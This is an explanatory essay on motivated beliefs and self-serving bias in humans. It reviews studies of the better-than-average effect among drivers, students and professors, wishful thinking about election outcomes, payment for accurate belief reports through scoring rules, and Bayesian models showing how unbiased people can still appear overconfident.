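# Motivated beliefs and self-serving bias: how far people overestimate their own skill and the political outcomes they want

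## What a motivated belief is and how researchers test for one

A driver who thinks he drives better than most people may be right, and so may a voter who is sure her candidate will win next month's election. But when researchers ask large groups such questions, too many people rate themselves better than most drivers for all of them to be right, and supporters of rival candidates each expect their own to win. People tend to give the answers they would like to be true. Psychologists, economists and political scientists have measured this tendency for decades, and they still disagree about how much of it the wish itself causes.

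A *motivated belief* is a belief that a person holds partly because they gain from holding it, and not only because of the evidence. Bénabou and Tirole (2016), in *Mindful Economics*, describe such beliefs as the result of a trade-off, usually not a conscious one, between accuracy and desirability. For example, a driver's high opinion of his driving is motivated if it would be lower were he indifferent to how well he drove. A motivated belief can still be true, because the definition concerns why a person holds it.

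*Self-serving bias* is a tendency to reach conclusions that favour oneself. Psychologists also use the phrase in an older, narrower sense, for the habit of crediting successes to oneself and blaming failures on circumstances. *Exploring Causes of the Self-serving Bias* (Shepperd, Malone and Sweeny, 2008) gives the example of drivers who blame an accident on the weather, the car or the other driver, but credit a near miss to their own alertness and skill.

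*Wishful thinking*, or desirability bias, means judging an outcome more likely because one wants it. A voter who expects their preferred candidate to win may be doing this. The correlation between whom people want to win and whom they expect to win is called the *preference–expectation link*, a neutral term because wishful thinking is only one possible cause.

People can misjudge how well they performed or how they rank against others. Moore and Healy (2008) illustrate both errors with a quiz in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*. A student who thinks he answered five of ten questions correctly, when he answered three, shows *overestimation*. A student who thinks her score was the best in the class, when half the class beat it, shows *overplacement*. (A third kind of overconfidence, *overprecision*, is being too sure that one's beliefs are accurate, and it isn't necessarily self-flattering.)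 The distinction between overestimation and overplacement matters because the two often go in opposite directions. On hard tasks, people tend to overestimate their scores but believe they did worse than others, whereas on easy tasks they tend to underestimate their scores but believe they did better than others.

### Why someone might value a belief

Bénabou and Tirole treat beliefs as things that people can want. In standard economic models, by contrast, information only helps people make choices, and they can ignore any they have no use for, so a false belief is never worth having. Some beliefs are pleasant, such as the belief that one is clever or that a hoped-for victory is coming. Confidence also helps people act, because someone who expects effort to pay off is more likely to start a long project and to stay with it when tempted to stop. And people who are convinced of their own talent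 or honesty can more easily convince others. The biologist Robert Trivers and the psychologist William von Hippel have proposed that humans evolved the capacity to deceive themselves because of this last benefit.

Economists have built formal models of these motives, and the main prediction is that people distort a belief more when they care about it and less when a mistake would do them more harm. A voter who misjudges an election loses almost nothing, because her single vote almost never decides the result, but a driver who overrates himself may crash on an icy road.

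The theory also allows motivated beliefs to be unflattering. An athlete who needs a reason to keep training may benefit from attributing her past wins to luck, and Bénabou and Tirole count this defensive pessimism as motivated too. Because the theory allows errors in both directions, almost any error could pass as motivated unless researchers say in advance which belief would be useful to the person.

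A motivated belief differs from an ordinary mistake in that it leans toward what a person wants to believe. If a man who already doubts his looks hears an ambiguous remark about them, plain confirmation bias, the habit of reading new evidence as support for what one already thinks, will lead him to take it as further proof that he is unattractive. If he wants to think well of himself, he will hear a compliment. According to Bénabou and Tirole, the great majority of people hear the compliment, and the negative interpretation occurs mainly among the clinically depressed. They add that education and analytical skill protect people against many ordinary errors but give little protection against motivated beliefs. On charged political subjects, more skilled people sometimes distort the evidence more.

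### Four other explanations for the same answers

Finding that most drivers rate themselves above average, or that most voters expect their own side to win, is not enough to show that these beliefs are motivated, because at least four other explanations fit the same answers.

People may not believe what they say. The voter may tell an interviewer that her candidate will win as a show of loyalty, because she loses nothing if she is wrong. Researchers call this *expressive responding* or cheap talk. The driver may simply be boasting. Politeness can have the opposite effect. In an experiment that Shepperd and colleagues recount, participants claimed more credit for a group's success when they thought their claims would stay private than when they expected the whole group to see them. An unpaid public answer may therefore understate a person's opinion of themselves as easily as overstate it.

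It is also possible to reason correctly and still end up with a lean. The usual standard of correct reasoning is *Bayesian updating*: changing a probability in response to evidence by exactly the amount that Bayes' rule prescribes. In words, the rule tells a person to take the odds she gave a claim beforehand and multiply them by how many times likelier the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. For example:

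- A student gives even odds to being in the top half of her class, and a test that is right three times in four places her there. The odds become 3 to 1, so she should now believe it with 75% probability.
- Had the same test placed her in the bottom half, she should have dropped to 25%.

Following the rule does not guarantee a true belief, because the result depends on the person's evidence. The driver knows a good deal about his own driving and very little about anyone else's. Moore and Healy show that this difference alone can produce overplacement. Someone who finds a quiz easier than she expected will rightly infer that the others probably found it easy too. But she has less evidence about them than about herself, so she raises her estimate of their scores by less than her estimate of her own. As a result, most people taking the quiz end up thinking they beat the average.

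People also hold different information. Thaler (2020), in *The Fake News Effect*, points out that Democrats and Republicans often start from different beliefs and follow different news outlets, and that their disagreement can be consistent with Bayes' rule. The voter who is sure of victory may live on a street full of her candidate's posters and have friends who all vote as she does. If she is wrong, it may be because she assumed the rest of the country votes like her neighbors and friends.

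Finally, the belief may have produced the wish. Some voters may come to like a candidate because they think he will win, and people with good reason to think they drive well may come to care about driving for that reason. A researcher would then find that people's wishes closely match their expectations, even though the wishes had not influenced the expectations.

Rational and motivated learning often look similar, as Little and Nunnari (2025) observe in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, so it is hard to tell them apart by watching how people react to news. The theoretical paper *Directional motives and different priors are observationally equivalent* models people who care both about accuracy and about reaching a favoured conclusion. For every such person, there is an unbiased counterpart with different starting beliefs who would hold the same beliefs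 after any piece of evidence. In that model, comparing how the two parties' supporters respond to information cannot reveal a motive, however many rounds of information the researcher provides. Experimenters therefore have to design tests for which the two explanations predict different results.

### Paying for accurate answers

Insincerity is the easiest problem to address, because people usually lose nothing by answering insincerely. Economists often pay for accuracy when measuring beliefs. Schlag, Tremewan and van der Weele (2014), in *A Penny for Your Thoughts*, trace this practice to the philosopher Frank Ramsey, who they say proposed in 1926 that the best way to measure the probability a person assigns to an event is to offer bets at varying odds.

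The payment has to follow a formula that rewards honest reports, and the most obvious formula rewards exaggeration instead. Suppose the voter privately gives her candidate a 60% chance of winning. A researcher offers her one cent for each percentage point she reports if the candidate wins, and the rest of the dollar if the candidate loses. She would earn 52 cents on average by reporting 60%, and 60 cents by reporting 100%.

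A *proper scoring rule* is a payment formula under which a person who wants the most money on average does best by reporting his or her true probability. The best-known example, the quadratic scoring rule, goes back to a score that Glenn Brier proposed in 1950:

payment = 1 − (outcome − report)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and the report is the stated probability. If the voter reports 60%, she receives 1 − (1 − 0.6)² = 0.84 when her candidate wins and 1 − (0 − 0.6)² = 0.64 when her candidate loses. She thinks a win has a 60% chance, so she expects 0.6 × 0.84 + 0.4 × 0.64 = 0.76. If she reports 90%, she receives 0.99 for a win and 0.19 for a loss, so she expects 0.67.

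| Report | Payment if the candidate wins | Payment if the candidate loses | Average payment for someone who believes 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| 70% | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.75 |
| 80% | 0.96 | 0.36 | 0.72 |
| 90% | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.67 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.60 |

In his lecture slides on belief elicitation, *ExpEcon Methods*, Healy proves with a line of calculus that a person maximizes her expected payoff by reporting her true belief. If she believes *p* and reports *q*, she expects to earn a fraction 1 − *p*(1 − *p*) − (*q* − *p*)² of the prize, and only the last term depends on her report. Exaggerating by 30 percentage points therefore lowers her expected payoff by 0.3² = 0.09 of the prize, or nine cents if the prize is a dollar.

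A ten-point exaggeration costs only one cent, and a voter who enjoys declaring for her side might accept even the nine-cent loss. The rule also assumes that people care only about their average winnings. Someone who dislikes risk will shade her report toward 50%, where the payment is the same whatever happens. Experimenters have tried to fix this by paying in chances of winning a set prize instead of in money. In theory, anyone who wants the best chance of winning should then report honestly.

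Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested that version on students at the University of Pittsburgh. They told participants the exact probability that a computer had picked a red urn over a blue one, then asked them to report it, with an $8 prize at stake. When participants could see the detailed payoffs, many gave answers closer to 50% than the number they had just read. Without those details, participants gave far fewer false answers and showed no systematic bias toward 50%. Danz and colleagues also repeated a well-known study of how men and women judge their chances in a tournament. Men were more overconfident than women when participants did not see the payoff details, and the gap disappeared when they did. If a bias shrinks when participants are paid for accuracy, the payment scheme may have caused this by pushing everyone's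 answers toward 50%.

Healy's *PJ's Elicitation Toolbox* recommends another method, a list of choices between $10 if the event happens and $10 with a stated chance, which rises from 0% to 100% down the list. The row at which a person switches to the stated chance gives her probability for the event. Whether such complex methods are worth using depends on the setting. Danz and colleagues cite several studies in which paid answers were more accurate than unpaid ones. But *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, by Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon, compares methods online and finds that the complex ones did not always yield better data than simply asking.

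With these cautions, paying for accuracy helps show which answers are sincere. A lean that persists when accuracy earns money is probably sincere, and the evidence is stronger when more money is at stake. If the lean vanishes, the reason is less clear. People may have been cheering, or they may have been careless and started to think once they were paid. Under Bénabou and Tirole's theory, they may also have given up a real motivated belief because keeping it would lose them money. Another problem is that people can look up the answer if it is already known. Graham, a researcher quoted in PsyPost's *Expressive responding not to blame for partisan economic views after Trump win*, avoids this by paying for predictions about events that have not happened yet, which he calls "betting on the future".

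People's choices can also show whether they believe what they say. Bénabou (2015), in *The Economics of Motivated Beliefs*, describes a study by Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey of about 700 people who had a parent with Huntington's disease, an inherited and fatal brain disorder, and who had not taken the genetic test for it. As symptoms worsened, clinicians' estimates of the chance of disease rose as high as 99%, while the participants' own estimates stayed near 40% on average. Fewer than 5% ever took the test. People who had tested positive were more likely to retire early, divorce or make large financial changes. The untested, even those with a high objective risk, behaved much like people with no risk, which suggests they believed their own low estimates even though no one paid them to be accurate.

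Neither payment nor conduct, however, can rule out that people had limited or different information, or that their wish followed from their belief. The most powerful way to rule these out is to assign people's interests at random. Bénabou and Tirole describe a 1995 experiment in which Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues gave pairs of participants the same file from a lawsuit over a traffic accident and randomly assigned one to represent the plaintiff and the other the defendant. Each then predicted, for money, how the judge had ruled. When participants learned their roles before reading the file, the two sides' predictions differed widely, and their settlement talks often stalled at a cost to both. When they learned their roles only after reading, the gap was far smaller. Because both sides had the same documents and their interests were assigned at random, neither private information nor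 a prior belief can explain the difference between the groups. The effect of timing suggests that wishes influenced how people read the evidence more than how they interpreted it afterwards.

Because researchers cannot randomly assign voters to parties, Little and Nunnari randomise when participants learn about partisan endorsements of a ballot proposition. Under Bayes' rule, the order of information should not affect the final belief. If it does, one possible reason is that knowing the party's position changed how people treated what they read next.

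## Surveys in which people compare themselves with others

Most of what psychologists know about self-assessment comes from studies without payments or randomly assigned interests. Researchers ask people how they compare with others and check whether more than half claim to be above the median. They usually find that most people rate themselves above the average person, which psychologists call the *better-than-average effect*.

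### Drivers, students and professors

The best-known example concerns driving. Svenson (1981), in *Are We All Less Risky and More Skillful Than Our Fellow Drivers?*, questioned 161 students, 81 in the United States and 80 in Sweden. Some judged how safely they drove and others how skilfully. They compared themselves with the other participants in the same experiment and marked their own position, from the bottom of that group to the top. At most half of any group can rank above its median, the exact middle position. Koppel, Andersson and colleagues (2023), in *We are all less risky and more skillful than our fellow drivers*, restate the results:

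| | Safety: share above the middle | Safety: median answer | Skill: share above the middle | Skill: median answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 88% | 81–90% band | 93% | 61–70% band |
| Sweden | 77% | 71–80% band | 69% | 51–60% band |

Nearly all the Americans put themselves in the top half of the group for skill, but the typical claim was not far above the middle. Half of them claimed to be among the safest 20% of the group.

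Each percentage comes from only about 40 students. Koppel and colleagues therefore repeated the study in 2019 with 1,203 American drivers recruited online, who compared themselves with other drivers in their state. On a scale like Svenson's, 93% rated themselves safer than the median driver and 91% more skilled. But that scale goes straight from a 41–50% band to a 51–60% band, so drivers who think they are exactly average have to choose one or the other. When the researchers added an option for exactly 50%, 15% of the people judging their skill chose it, and the share claiming above-median skill fell to 78%. The share claiming above-median safety was almost unchanged, at 91%.

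One advantage of Svenson's version over the replication is that his students compared themselves with one another, so some of them must have been wrong. The replication's online sample could in principle drive better than the rest of its state, though it is hard to see why the difference would be large enough for 91% to be correct.

The same doubt applies to a much larger survey by the College Board, which runs the SAT college entrance test. *The Better-Than-Average Effect in Comparative Self-Evaluation* (Zell, Strickhouser and colleagues, 2019) reports that among a million test-takers in 1976–77, 60% considered themselves above average in athletic ability, 70% in leadership and 85% in getting along with others. Teenagers who apply to college are not a cross-section of their age group, and perhaps most of them really are better leaders than other people their age. Still, more students claimed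 to be above average at getting along with others, which nobody measures, than at athletics, where competition shows people how good they are.

In another survey from the 1970s, 94% of faculty at the University of Nebraska rated themselves above-average teachers. Dunning, Leuenberger and Sherman (1995) write that this "cannot possibly be true" and blame self-serving definitions of success, with each professor defining good teaching as whatever he or she does well. The 94% could all be above average if a few very bad teachers pulled the average down, but a question about the median, like Svenson's, avoids this problem.

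### Traits that people want and can control

If people flatter themselves, they should do it most on the qualities they most want to have. *Global Self-Evaluation as Determined by the Desirability and Controllability of Trait Adjectives* (Alicke, 1985) tested this with three groups of participants. Two groups rated how desirable various traits were and how much control a person has over them. Most people would say, for example, that a person can choose to be considerate but not to be clever. Alicke used these ratings to pick 154 adjectives covering four levels of desirability and two of controllability. The third group rated how well each adjective described themselves and, separately, the average college student.

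The more desirable a trait was, the more participants attributed it to themselves compared with the average student. Among the most desirable traits, the gap was wider for those that people can control. Participants attributed undesirable traits to themselves less than to the average student, especially faults that a person could have avoided. Alicke thought it useful for people to see their good points as their own doing and their bad points as caused by outside forces.

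*Replication and Extension of Alicke (1985) Better-Than-Average Effect* (Ziano, Mok and Feldman, 2020) repeated the study with 1,573 American online workers and 149 traits. People again rated themselves higher than others on desirable traits, and desirability accounted for 54% of the variation in the gap between ratings of self and others. Controllability had an additional effect, but it accounted for only 7%.

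### The size of the effect

Zell and colleagues pooled 291 separate samples from 124 published articles, covering 965,307 people. Five of the samples supplied about 920,000 of those people, and the other 286 averaged 158 each. The researchers used a statistical model that keeps very large studies from dominating the average.

The average effect was 0.78 standard deviations, meaning that the typical person's self-rating was above "average" by about three-quarters of the usual spread in people's answers. If the answers followed a bell curve, about 78% of people would rate themselves above average. Typical effects in social and personality psychology are closer to 0.43. But the true effect varied a lot between studies, with a standard deviation of about 0.54, and ranged from close to zero in some settings to well above one in others.

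Some of this variation follows a pattern:

- **Traits and abilities.** The effect was 0.89 for personality traits and 0.51 for abilities, which are easier to check.
- **Good and bad qualities.** In 36 samples that rated both, people claimed good qualities (0.92) more than they denied bad ones (0.62).
- **Age and sex.** The effect shrank with age, from a predicted 0.88 at 20 to 0.44 at 70. Men and women did not differ.
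- **Students and others.** Students and non-students gave almost identical results, so the effect is not a peculiarity of undergraduates.

The influence of culture is harder to judge. Across all the studies, East Asian samples did not differ significantly from European American ones, which in this review include Australians and Britons. But in 11 samples where the same researchers tested both groups, the effect was 0.98 for European Americans and 0.40 for East Asians. Three of those comparisons separated individualistic traits, such as being independent, from collectivistic ones, such as being loyal. East Asians showed a much smaller effect than European Americans on the individualistic traits (0.41 against 1.20), but the two groups were about equal on the collectivistic traits (1.03 against 0.96). This fits the idea that people everywhere overrate themselves on the traits their culture values,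 but there were only three comparisons, and the review covered only articles in English.

Journals tend to prefer striking results, so an average of published studies can exaggerate an effect, and Zell and colleagues included only published ones. In one check, they estimated what the average would be if journals had been filtering out weak results. Mild filtering hardly changed it. The most severe filtering they modelled brought the overall effect down to 0.50, and some parts of the literature held up much worse than others:

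| Type of study | Average effect | Effect if journals had filtered results severely |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| One scale, from worse to better than average | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| A choice between "above" and "below" average | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| Separate ratings of self and the average person | 0.70 | 0.47 |
| Placing oneself by percentile | 0.62 | 0.21 |
| Abilities, by any type of question | 0.51 | 0.09 |

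The severe case is a stress test, not an estimate. Still, the weak spots matter, because a percentile rank on an ability is the kind of answer that can most clearly be wrong. The preregistered driving replication by Koppel and colleagues helps, because it found a very large effect for an ability on percentile scales. But driving is a familiar skill that most adults think they have mastered, and people tend to rate themselves *below* average at hard tasks, a result that Korbmacher, Kwan and Feldman replicated in *Both better and worse than others depending on difficulty*.

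### How the question changes the answer

As the table shows, people flatter themselves more when they compare themselves with others on a single scale than when they rate themselves and the average person separately. Chambers and Windschitl, in *Biases in Social Comparative Judgments*, explain how this could happen without any wish to look good. A student asked "How athletic are you compared with your classmates?" thinks mainly about her own athletic ability, which she knows well, and gives too little weight to her classmates'. Rating them separately makes her consider them too. Zell and colleagues cite experiments in which people also flattered themselves less when asked how the average person compared with them.

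Vague answer scales also distort these comparisons. Moore (2007), in *When good = better than average*, argued that people confuse doing well with doing better than others, especially when a scale has only verbal labels. In his first experiment, 139 students at Carnegie Mellon University took either an easy trivia quiz, with an average score of 8.9 out of 10, or a hard one, with an average of 2.0. They then compared themselves with others who had taken the same quiz. On a scale from 1 ("well below average") to 7 ("well above average"), the quiz's difficulty accounted for 29% of the variation in their answers. When Moore asked what percentage of the group had scored below them, difficulty accounted for 14%. Answers on the verbal scale also followed students' raw scores more closely than their rank, although the question was about rank.

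In Moore's last experiment, participants saw the quiz scores of two strangers and rated each stranger compared with the other. Some saw scores of 8 and 9 on the easy quiz. One stranger did better by exactly as much as the other did worse, so the two ratings should average 4, the midpoint of the seven-point scale. With labels from "much worse" to "much better", they averaged 4.27, as if each stranger had done better than the other. With labels from "3 points worse" to "3 points better", they averaged 4.03. Participants had no reason to flatter the strangers, and exact labels nearly eliminated the error, so they evidently knew the right answer but misstated it on the vague scale.

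This confusion probably explains only part of the better-than-average effect, as Moore himself says. His participants overshot the midpoint by about a quarter of a point, while the drivers in the replication overshot it by 1.3 to 1.5 points on the same kind of seven-point scale, though the tasks differ too much for an exact comparison. A large majority of the drivers also placed themselves above the middle on percentile scales, where this confusion should matter less.

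It also matters whom people compare themselves with. Chambers and Windschitl describe a study in which Perloff and Fetzer asked people about their risk of various misfortunes. Participants thought they were safer than the average student, but about as safe as a close friend or a sibling. Their estimates of their own risk stayed the same in each comparison, but they thought the average student was at greater risk than their friends were. One reason may be that the words "average person" bring to mind a typical victim, such as a reckless teenager for car accidents. With personality traits, too, people flattered themselves less when they compared themselves with a student they had watched on video or met in person than with the average student, though they still flattered themselves somewhat.

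People may simply judge individuals more favorably than groups. In another study, nursing students thought a randomly chosen classmate was less likely than the rest of the class to suffer misfortunes such as divorce. It's unclear why they would want this to be true of someone picked at random. Similarly, people in other research rated songs picked at random from a set of good ones as better than the others in the set.

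Two other experiments described by Zell and colleagues are better evidence that people's wishes play a part. In one, participants saw the ratings they had earlier given themselves, presented as the average person's, and still rated themselves as better. Ignorance about other people cannot easily explain this, because participants had the supposed average in front of them, but a habit of answering "better than average" could. In the other, from 2012, people who had just received negative feedback about their intelligence showed a larger better-than-average effect than people who had received none. Chambers and Windschitl had written in 2004 that they knew of no experiment in which a threat to self-esteem increased the bias. The 2012 result isn't decisive, because criticism that clashes with people's view of themselves may prompt them to recall evidence for that view, whether or not the view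 is pleasant.

### Explaining success and failure

The older sense of *self-serving bias* concerns what people think caused their results. Experiments can study this with more control than a survey of drivers. Experimenters give participants a task, tell them at random that they did well or badly, and ask how much ability, effort, luck and the difficulty of the task contributed to their result. The two groups are equally able on average, but those told they succeeded tend to credit ability and effort, while those told they failed are more likely to blame bad luck or a hard task.

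In *Self-Serving Biases in the Attribution of Causality*, Dale Miller and Michael Ross (1975) reviewed the early experiments and doubted that they showed wishful reasoning. Most people expect to succeed at what they try, so it is sensible for them to look for an outside cause when they fail. Miller and Ross found some evidence that people take credit for success, but very little that they protect themselves after failure.

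In *Ego Involvement and Attributions for Success and Failure*, Miller (1976) tried to separate the effect of wanting to do well from the effect of expecting to. After participants completed a test of social perceptiveness, Miller led some to believe that it was a valid measure of an important ability and others to believe that it was not, then gave them invented results. These beliefs could not have affected how hard participants tried, because they had already finished the test. Those who thought the test mattered took more credit for success and less blame for failure. This is stronger evidence of motive than any percentage of drivers who rate themselves above average, because Miller randomly assigned whether participants thought the test was important.

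Mezulis, Abramson and colleagues (2004) pooled 266 studies in *Is There a Universal Positivity Bias in Attributions?* to measure the size of self-serving bias. They counted people as biased if they attributed good events to more internal (due to themselves), stable (likely to last) and global (affecting many parts of life) causes than bad events. The average difference was 0.96 standard deviations, larger than the better-than-average effect. It was 1.05 in samples from the United States, 0.70 in other Western samples and 0.30 in Asian ones. People with depression showed a much weaker bias of 0.21, though still in their favour. It is unclear from this comparison whether depression weakens the bias or people who lack the bias are more prone to depression.

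Allen, Robson and colleagues (2020) pooled 69 studies of competitive sport and found a smaller difference, 0.62 standard deviations, in how athletes explain their own wins and losses, along with some signs of publication bias. The effect may be smaller in sport because coaches and teammates have usually seen the match and can contradict an excuse. The sports figure therefore does not replace the 2004 average for people in general, but it is a reason not to expect an effect of nearly one standard deviation everywhere.

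### What unpaid self-ratings cannot show

Researchers who run these surveys rarely measure how good the respondents actually are. If 93% of a group claim to be in its better half, at least 43% of the group must be wrong, but researchers cannot tell which people from the survey alone. People can also overestimate themselves and still know how they compare with others. If every student in a class overestimated her mark by ten points, the estimates would still rank the students correctly. In practice, people's self-ratings are only loosely related to their performance. Zell and colleagues cite a synthesis of 22 meta-analyses in which the average correlation between people's ratings of their abilities and objective measures of performance was 0.29, where 0 would mean no linear relation and 1 a perfect one.

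We also can't tell from unpaid ratings whether people mean what they say or, if they do, whether they believe it because they want it to be true. Zell and colleagues found that people who rate themselves further above average tend to have higher self-esteem, with a correlation of 0.34. This may be because people enjoy thinking well of themselves and adjust their beliefs to suit, or because people who already feel confident give themselves higher marks on any scale.

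## How unbiased people could rate themselves above average

People can reason well and still wrongly place themselves in the better half of a group, just as a forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain has not made a mistake just because the day stays dry. Benoît and Dubra (2011), in *Apparent Overconfidence*, argue that a survey like Svenson's does not show bias just because most people rate themselves above the median, since people who all follow Bayes' rule could give the same answers. They do not claim that people are unbiased.

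### How 60% of drivers can expect to be in the top third

Their argument is easiest to follow through an example from an earlier working paper, *Overconfidence?* (Benoît and Dubra, 2007). Suppose that a third of all drivers have low skill, a third medium and a third high, and that their chances of causing an accident in a given period are 80%, 40% and zero. Drivers know these figures but not their own skill, so at first each gives himself a one-in-three chance of belonging to each group. Then everyone drives for a while. Out of 300 drivers:

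| Skill | Drivers | Cause an accident | Cause no accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| Medium | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| High | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| All | 300 | 120 | 180 |

A driver with a clean record knows that 100 of the 180 drivers with clean records are highly skilled, so he should put his chance of being in the top third at 100/180, or about 56%. This means that 60% of all drivers can correctly infer from their records that they are probably in the top third, even though 80 of them are not.

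This can happen even if the best drivers sometimes have accidents. Suppose instead that the chances of an accident are 47 in 80 for low skill, 45 in 80 for medium and 4 in 80 for high. With 80 drivers at each level, 33 low-skill, 35 medium-skill and 76 high-skill drivers have no accident, for a total of 144 out of 240. That is 60% again, and each of the 144 should estimate their chance of being in the top third at 76/144, or about 53%.

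In both versions, the minority of drivers who have an accident get strong evidence that they drive badly, and the rest get mild evidence that they drive well. But on a task that most people fail, a few people get strong evidence of talent and the rest get mild evidence that they lack it, so most can reasonably rank themselves below the middle.

### The most that unbiased people can claim

There is still a limit to how many unbiased people can rate themselves highly. Suppose everyone in a group states the probability that they are in its top third. If nobody is biased, about 60% of the people who say 60% are in the top third, and likewise for every other answer. The probabilities therefore add up to about a third of the number of people in the group, so they must average about one third.

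Now let a share *x* of the group each give a probability of at least *q* to being in the top share *y*. These people alone add at least *x* × *q* to the group's average, and nobody else can add less than zero. Since the average must equal *y*,

*x* · *q* ≤ *y*

The accident-free drivers in the first example are exactly at this limit, because 0.6 × 5/9 = 1/3. *Does the Better-Than-Average Effect Show That People Are Overconfident?* (Benoît, Dubra and Moore, 2013) also proves the converse, that for any claim within the limit, some pattern of evidence would lead unbiased people to make it.

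Suppose that people who place themselves in the top tenth mean that they are probably there, so that *q* is just over one half. The limit is then twice the size of the group they claim to belong to. Up to 20% of people can place themselves in the top tenth and up to half in the top quarter, while almost everyone can claim to be in the top half. Benoît and Dubra apply this test to Svenson's four sets of answers. The table gives one comparison for each:

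| Svenson's question | Claim | Share who made it | Most that unbiased people could make it | Result for all the answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden, safety | Top 30% | 51% | 60% | Pass |
| Sweden, skill | Top half | 69% | Almost 100% | Pass |
| United States, safety | Top 20% | At least 50% | 40% | Fail |
| United States, skill | Top 20% | 46% | 40% | Fail |

Unbiased people could produce the famous result that 93% of Americans claimed above-median skill. The American answers on skill are inconsistent with unbiased ratings only because too many students put themselves near the very top, and with about 40 students answering, the excess is two or three people. The excess on safety is larger. Benoît and colleagues also state that 82.5% of the Americans placed their skill in the top 30%, which is inconsistent with a median answer in the 61–70% band. That figure is probably for safety, and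 it would far exceed the 60% limit for unbiased people.

### What people mean by a rank

The test assumes that people who rank themselves in the top fifth think they are more likely than not to be there, but Svenson's students may have meant something else. Benoît and Dubra imagine a woman who has to rank her reaction time without having measured it. Her most likely time would put her in the eighth tenth of the population, counting from the slowest. The time she is equally likely to beat or miss would put her in the seventh, and her average expected time in the sixth, so she could give any of these three answers without being wrong.

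If people rank themselves by their expected skill, a ranking survey cannot detect bias. Suppose that of 100 drivers, one scores 0, one scores 100, and the other 98 score 50. The 99 drivers other than the worst learn only that they are not the worst. Each of them should then expect to score (98 × 50 + 100)/99, or about 50.5, which is more than 99 of the 100 drivers actually score. So 99% of drivers can correctly say that their expected skill exceeds the actual skill of 99% of drivers. Benoît and Dubra prove that *any* set of rankings can arise in this way. But each of these 99 drivers is almost certain to be exactly average, so I doubt many people answer surveys like this, and the test based on "probably" seems fairer.

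That test is lenient because it allows any pattern of evidence, including ones in which bad drivers sometimes get better news than good drivers do. If better drivers always have a better chance of good news, unbiased people could no longer give some of the answers that pass the test. For example, they couldn't place almost nobody in the bottom half and nearly equal shares in the top two quarters. But they could still place one-eighth of people in each of the bottom two quarters and three-eighths in each of the top two, so it isn't obvious that a stricter rule would show the Swedish drivers to be biased.

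A group's self-ratings can be consistent with unbiased reasoning even if its members rank themselves higher than their own driving records justify. The argument also depends on uncertainty, because if all drivers knew their exact skill, a majority could not correctly rate themselves above the median. Someone who has driven for thirty years has a lot of evidence, so the argument is more persuasive for new drivers than for experienced ones, unless driving provides very poor evidence of skill.

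### Why easy quizzes and hard quizzes have opposite effects

In Benoît and Dubra's model, drivers know how skill is distributed and are unsure only of their own rank. In Moore and Healy's model, people are also unsure how hard the task is, and they have to guess how everyone else did from their own experience of it.

In an invented example, a student about to take a ten-question quiz expects that she and the others will score 5 on average. The quiz turns out to be easy, and she finishes feeling that she got 9. She knows that such feelings are unreliable, so she moves her estimate of her own score only 80% of the way from 5 to 9, to 8.2. A high score could mean that the quiz was easy for everyone or that she is good at this sort of quiz, so she moves her estimate of other people's scores only 60% of the way, to 7.4. She therefore rates herself 0.8 points above the others, although everyone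 scored 9.

| | True score, hers and everyone's | Her estimate of her own score | Her estimate of others' scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy quiz | 9 | 8.2 | 7.4 |
| Hard quiz | 1 | 1.8 | 2.6 |

After the easy quiz, she underestimates herself by 0.8 but still thinks she beat the others by 0.8. After the hard quiz, she overestimates herself but thinks she did worse than the others. She has no wish to look good or bad in either case.

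Bayes' rule fixes the 80% and 60%. Suppose that the variance (a standard measure of spread) is 6 for the difficulty of quizzes, 2 for people's skill at a given quiz, and 2 for the error in people's feelings about their own scores. Difficulty and skill both affect her own score, so she should trust her feeling about it by (6 + 2)/(6 + 2 + 2), or 80%. Only difficulty affects the others' scores too, so for them the figure is 6/10. (The formula printed in the paper uses the lower weight for her own score as well. That must be a slip, because it would make a student doubt a score that she knew exactly.)

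Moore and Healy tested the model on 82 students at Carnegie Mellon University. Each took 18 ten-question trivia quizzes, six easy, six medium and six hard. They earned up to $25 a quiz for ranking well against earlier participants, and up to $2 for each prediction under a quadratic scoring rule. Before and after each quiz, they gave a probability for every possible score, both for themselves and for one earlier participant picked at random. The researchers measured overplacement as the student's expected lead over that person minus the actual lead.

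| Quiz | Average score | Average estimate of own score | Overestimation | Overplacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8.86 | 8.64 | −0.22 | +0.48 |
| Medium | 5.92 | 5.93 | +0.01 | +0.04 |
| Hard | 0.71 | 1.50 | +0.79 | −1.36 |

As the model predicts, the two errors ran in opposite directions. Students did not improve over the 18 rounds, although they learned both true scores after every quiz. Before the quizzes, they expected both themselves and the other person to score 5.36 on average, so they showed no general belief that they were better than others. Averaged over the three levels of difficulty, overplacement was about −0.3 points, so any bias they had when paid for accuracy was slightly against themselves.

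The experiment does not show that the students reasoned perfectly, and Moore and Healy do not think they did. The model's predictions require only that people's estimates fall somewhere between what they expected and what they experienced, and careless reasoners' estimates will do that too. The students were also overconfident in a way the model doesn't explain, since the ranges they were about 90% confident in contained the true score only 73% of the time.

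### Tasks at which most people think they are below average

The below-average results are hard to explain as self-flattery. Moore and Healy cite work by Justin Kruger (1999), among others, in which people rated themselves below the median at difficult skills such as juggling and riding a unicycle. Beginning drivers think they are worse than average, while experienced drivers, like those Svenson studied, think they are better. Moore and Healy also describe a study in which participants faced a quiz on the native plants of the Amazon and on average gave themselves a 6% chance of beating a fellow student.

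People bet money on such beliefs. In Moore's experiment with an easy and a hard trivia quiz, students could bet up to $3 that they had outscored a randomly chosen opponent who took the same quiz. They bet an average of $1.64 after the easy quiz and $1.01 after the hard one. On average, they ranked themselves at the 59th percentile after the easy quiz and the 40th after the hard one, though both groups should have averaged about 50.

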